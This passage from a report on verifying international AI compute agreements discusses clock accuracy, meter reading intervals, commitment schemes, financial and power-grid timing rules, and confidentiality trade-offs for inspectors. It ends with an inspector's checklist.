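Those logs can't reveal a common shift, so the inspector also needs a clock that the operator can't adjust, to compare with the site's time server and a few ordinary machines. The clock can be inexpensive and doesn't need a constant satellite signal. If it drifts by 1 ppm, it will be off by 2.6 seconds after 30 days, so the inspector can still use it to detect a shift of several minutes.

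Power meters need a maximum interval between readings, because a forger can place the end of a job anywhere between two readings. Regular commitments to the scheduler, network and meter records fix their contents before the operator knows which records the inspector will request. If the operator sends the commitments to an outside timestamping service, the agreement could adopt the European Union's standards for qualified timestamps, which cover how a service binds a time to data and how accurate its time source is.

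A hash is useless if the operator has deleted the record it was computed from. The agreement therefore needs a retention period and a rule that failing to produce a record counts against the operator. It also needs a deadline for explaining a missing commitment.

### What shorter intervals gain and cost

The earlier slack calculation used a site with 10,000 GPUs that runs 100 jobs a day on 1,000 GPUs each. For the end of one job, the slack was the 30 seconds between meter readings, plus 2 seconds for error in the meter's clock and 5 seconds for the servers to power down. The table below shows the effect of the meter interval if those additional 7 seconds apply to every start and end. The last column assumes one meter on each of 1,250 servers and 16 bytes per reading.

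| Time between readings | Slack per boundary | Most GPU-hours hidden per day | Meter data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 907 s | 50,389 | 1.9 MB |
| 30 seconds | 37 s | 2,056 | 58 MB |
| 10 seconds | 17 s | 944 | 173 MB |
| 1 second | 8 s | 444 | 1.7 GB |
| 0.1 seconds | 7.1 s | 394 | 17 GB |

Taking meter readings every second instead of every 30 seconds removes 78% of the hidden GPU-hours and produces about 630 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Taking them every tenth of a second produces ten times as much data and removes only another 11%, because clock error and power-down time make up most of the remaining slack. A more accurate clock would help more. If the meter's clock were within 50 milliseconds of UTC, one-second readings would leave 6.1 seconds of slack, or 339 GPU-hours a day.

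Shorter commitment intervals leave the operator fewer entries to rewrite. This site has 200 job starts and ends a day. With the 65-minute window from the earlier example (hourly commitments and five minutes for delivery), the operator could still rewrite about nine of them just before each delivery. With commitments every minute and a ten-second delivery time, the average falls to 0.16, so there is usually no job time to rewrite. The extra hashes take up almost no space, but the operator's software has only seconds to finish each batch, so more genuine records will miss their commitment and need to be marked as late.

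### Clock rules in finance and power grids

Stock markets and power grids already have binding clock rules, because investigators there also have to put events from many companies in order.

The EU's current rules for securities trading are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 12.6.2025* (2025). A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025) gives the regulation's final number as 2025/1155. The regulation's clock articles replaced a 2017 regulation on 2 March 2026, and their limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 12.6.2025* (2025).

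In the United States, brokers and exchanges report their orders to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017) sets the limits on clock error for the brokers FINRA oversees. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* gives the stricter limit for exchanges.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard PRC-002 covers devices that record faults and other disturbances on the grid. *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements* (Dagle, 2021) quotes the 2-millisecond limit from the standard's second version. The fifth version took effect on 1 April 2025, according to NERC's *Standards Compliance Bulletin* (2025).

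| Clocks | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| EU: high-frequency traders, and trading venues that respond within a millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| EU: slower trading venues | 1 millisecond |
| EU: trades that people agree by voice or negotiation | 1 second |
| US: exchanges | 100 microseconds |
| US: brokers | 50 milliseconds |
| US: brokers' clocks used only for manual orders | 1 second |
| North America: grid disturbance recorders | 2 milliseconds |

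All three sets of rules base their timing limits on how the timestamps will be used. The European Commission reasons that a finer clock would add little in manual trading, because people take time to record a deal after making it. Dagle lists grid timing needs ranging from 1 second for routine control data to 100 nanoseconds for locating a fault on a line. An AI agreement could likewise accept a larger error from a rack power unit than from a scheduler. NERC's companion standard for plants such as solar farms is a precedent. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *IEEE 2800 and PRC 028 DME Requirements for IBRs* (2024), it allows for the difficulty of carrying a clock signal around a plant.

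Experience also led regulators to tighten the limits. In 2016, American regulators cut the one-second limit for brokers (Markets Media, *SEC Tightens Clock-Sync Mandate*, 2016), partly to help detect "spoofing", in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel. For the power grid, Rowland's *Precise Timing for Electric Utility Operations* (2018) presents millisecond timing as a lesson of the 2003 blackout.

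#### How firms prove that they comply

EU trading firms must document how their clocks trace back to UTC. They must also identify the exact point in their systems where a record gets its timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangements at least once a year. Requiring data centers to identify that point would help an inspector determine whether a job's start time comes from the scheduler or from the first machine to begin work.

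FINRA requires more continuous evidence. Brokers must synchronize their clocks before the market opens each day and check them again during the day. They must keep five years of logs that record the result of each synchronization and every breach of the 50-millisecond limit, and periodically certify that they comply. The limit covers the clock's offset, its drift and the delay in receiving the time, so it is close to an error bound for a timestamp, but it excludes rounding and recording delay.

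A firm can follow such a rule and still get the wrong time from its source. The clock failure at NIST's Gaithersburg campus in December 2025 shifted the time by about 10 milliseconds, which is a fifth of the limit for American brokers but 100 times the strictest European limit.

NERC publishes worksheets for auditing compliance with its standards and runs an enforcement program. A badly set recorder may still go unnoticed until a disturbance, when engineers compare its times with those of neighboring recorders.

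#### What happens when they don't

Publicized penalties tend to be for inaccurate reports, and clocks are at most one possible cause of the errors. ThinkAdvisor (2026) counted 35 trade-reporting cases by FINRA in 2025, with about $5.9 million in fines. The largest fine, $1.4 million, went to Goldman Sachs for inaccurate audit-trail reports on 36.6 billion order events and inadequate supervision. ThinkAdvisor doesn't attribute the errors to clocks, so the case is weak evidence of how strictly FINRA enforces the clock rule.

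FINRA's rule also allows for honest faults. Under FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017), a broker may violate the rule through a "pattern or practice" of reporting times from unsynchronized clocks without reasonable justification. Brokers were supposed to report their own breaches above certain thresholds, but FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-09* (2017) postponed that duty until the thresholds were ready.

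The EU rules include a penalty that an AI agreement could copy. The EU is setting up a combined feed of share prices and trades from all its trading venues, which receive part of the revenue. If a venue's clocks are less accurate than the rules require, the feed's provider can suspend that venue's payments. The venue then has a week to submit further evidence, and gets the money back with interest if the evidence shows that it met the rules. The provider can decide against suspension if the cause was unusual or unavoidable. A similar rule in an AI agreement could temporarily count disputed chip-hours against the operator and credit them back if the operator finds the fault.

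### Why the same rules are too weak for a hostile state

Financial and grid rules deal mostly with careless firms. Cankaya, like Scher and Thiergart, plans for a well-resourced state as the adversary, and in Cankaya's worst case the government and all its domestic companies work together. Self-certification then proves little, since the operator could certify a false log.

A trade also leaves records with the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and usually an exchange, so a broker who changes a time contradicts records held by companies he doesn't control. A training job may leave records only with the operator and perhaps a utility owned by the same state.

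EU firms can take UTC from any timing center on an international list, and many of these centers are government laboratories. A state could order its laboratory to send false time to one data center and correct time to its other customers. Only comparison with a clock outside the state's control would expose this.

FINRA's "pattern or practice" test would also be too lenient, because an operator may need only one false time to avoid a rule that takes effect at midnight. But an AI agreement doesn't need microsecond accuracy, since meter intervals and power-down times already leave several seconds of slack. Its drafters could borrow the financial rules on documentation and log retention and focus on the inspector's clock and on commitments held outside the country.

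### What fine-grained times reveal

An operator's main objection would be that precise records expose trade secrets. A fast enough power meter shows the length of the roughly one-second training cycle described earlier, and a rival could use it to estimate the model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so

*parameters ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × cycle length / (6 × tokens per cycle)*.

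Suppose 512 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed assumed in the draft treaty's estimate, and the cycle lasts one second. A rival who guesses that each cycle processes a million tokens would estimate that the model has about 85 billion parameters, while a guess of four million tokens would give about 21 billion. The estimate is rough, but it could be valuable to a competitor who had no other information.

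Readings every ten seconds would hide most of this while still limiting the slack to 17 seconds. Detecting undeclared training from a facility's power use is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested needed at least two readings a second, because it looks for the same cycle that reveals the model's size.

Times can also expose customers. A chatbot site's power use and network traffic follow demand, so a rival could learn when a new product became popular. If the records include the time of every request, as they do at Trieste, someone who knows when a person used the service might find that person's request.

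#### Ways to check times without handing them over

Rounding timestamps is the simplest protection, but it adds slack. If the inspector sees one-second power readings with timestamps rounded down to the minute, the slack rises from 8 to about 67 seconds, and the GPU-hours that could be hidden each day rise from 444 to about 3,700.

The sealed system in Cankaya's design would avoid this. It could compare exact times on site and report only whether any two records differ by more than their error bounds, so confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It could also run the test for undeclared training and report only whether it found any.

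In this system, the operator would open only a random sample of the records. Suppose he has falsified 50 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and opening a false hour always exposes it. An inspector who checks 500 random hours, less than 6% of the year, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false hour. If only one hour is false, the chance is less than 6%. Inspectors should therefore always check the hours around a deadline too.

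These protections are largely untested. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested. Until both sides accept a sealed system, the operator has to show some exact times to human inspectors or agree to looser rules.

Operators may also object to the cost. Cankaya expects them to accept it only if it stays below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Clocks, logs and a few disks should cost far less than that at a site with thousands of AI chips. The sealed system would be more expensive because it needs its own secure computers.

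Baker and colleagues would limit the burden by covering only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread one training run over several smaller sites, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centers too. A compromise would require UTC, synchronization logs and commitments at every site with AI chips, but fast meters and sealed systems only at the large ones.

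### The inspector's checklist

1. Before the visit, list every source with its clock, time zone, error bound and the people who can alter it.
2. Check that every commitment arrived on time, and ask about any gaps.
3. On arrival, compare the site's time server and several ordinary machines with your own clock.
4. Choose the periods to examine, including a random sample and the hours around any deadline.
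5. Obtain the records for those periods and check them against the commitments. Where the agreement requires secrecy, do this and the comparisons below inside the sealed system.
6. Read the synchronization logs for steps, fast slews, restarts and missing stretches.
7. Convert all times to UTC and keep the raw values.
8. Within each source, check that job numbers run in order and causes come before effects.
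9. Compare the sources with one another and with outside records, and note every difference larger than the sum of the error bounds.
10. Look for an innocent cause of each difference, then put the unexplained ones to the operator under the agreed procedure.
11. Calculate the remaining slack and report how many GPU-hours it could hide.
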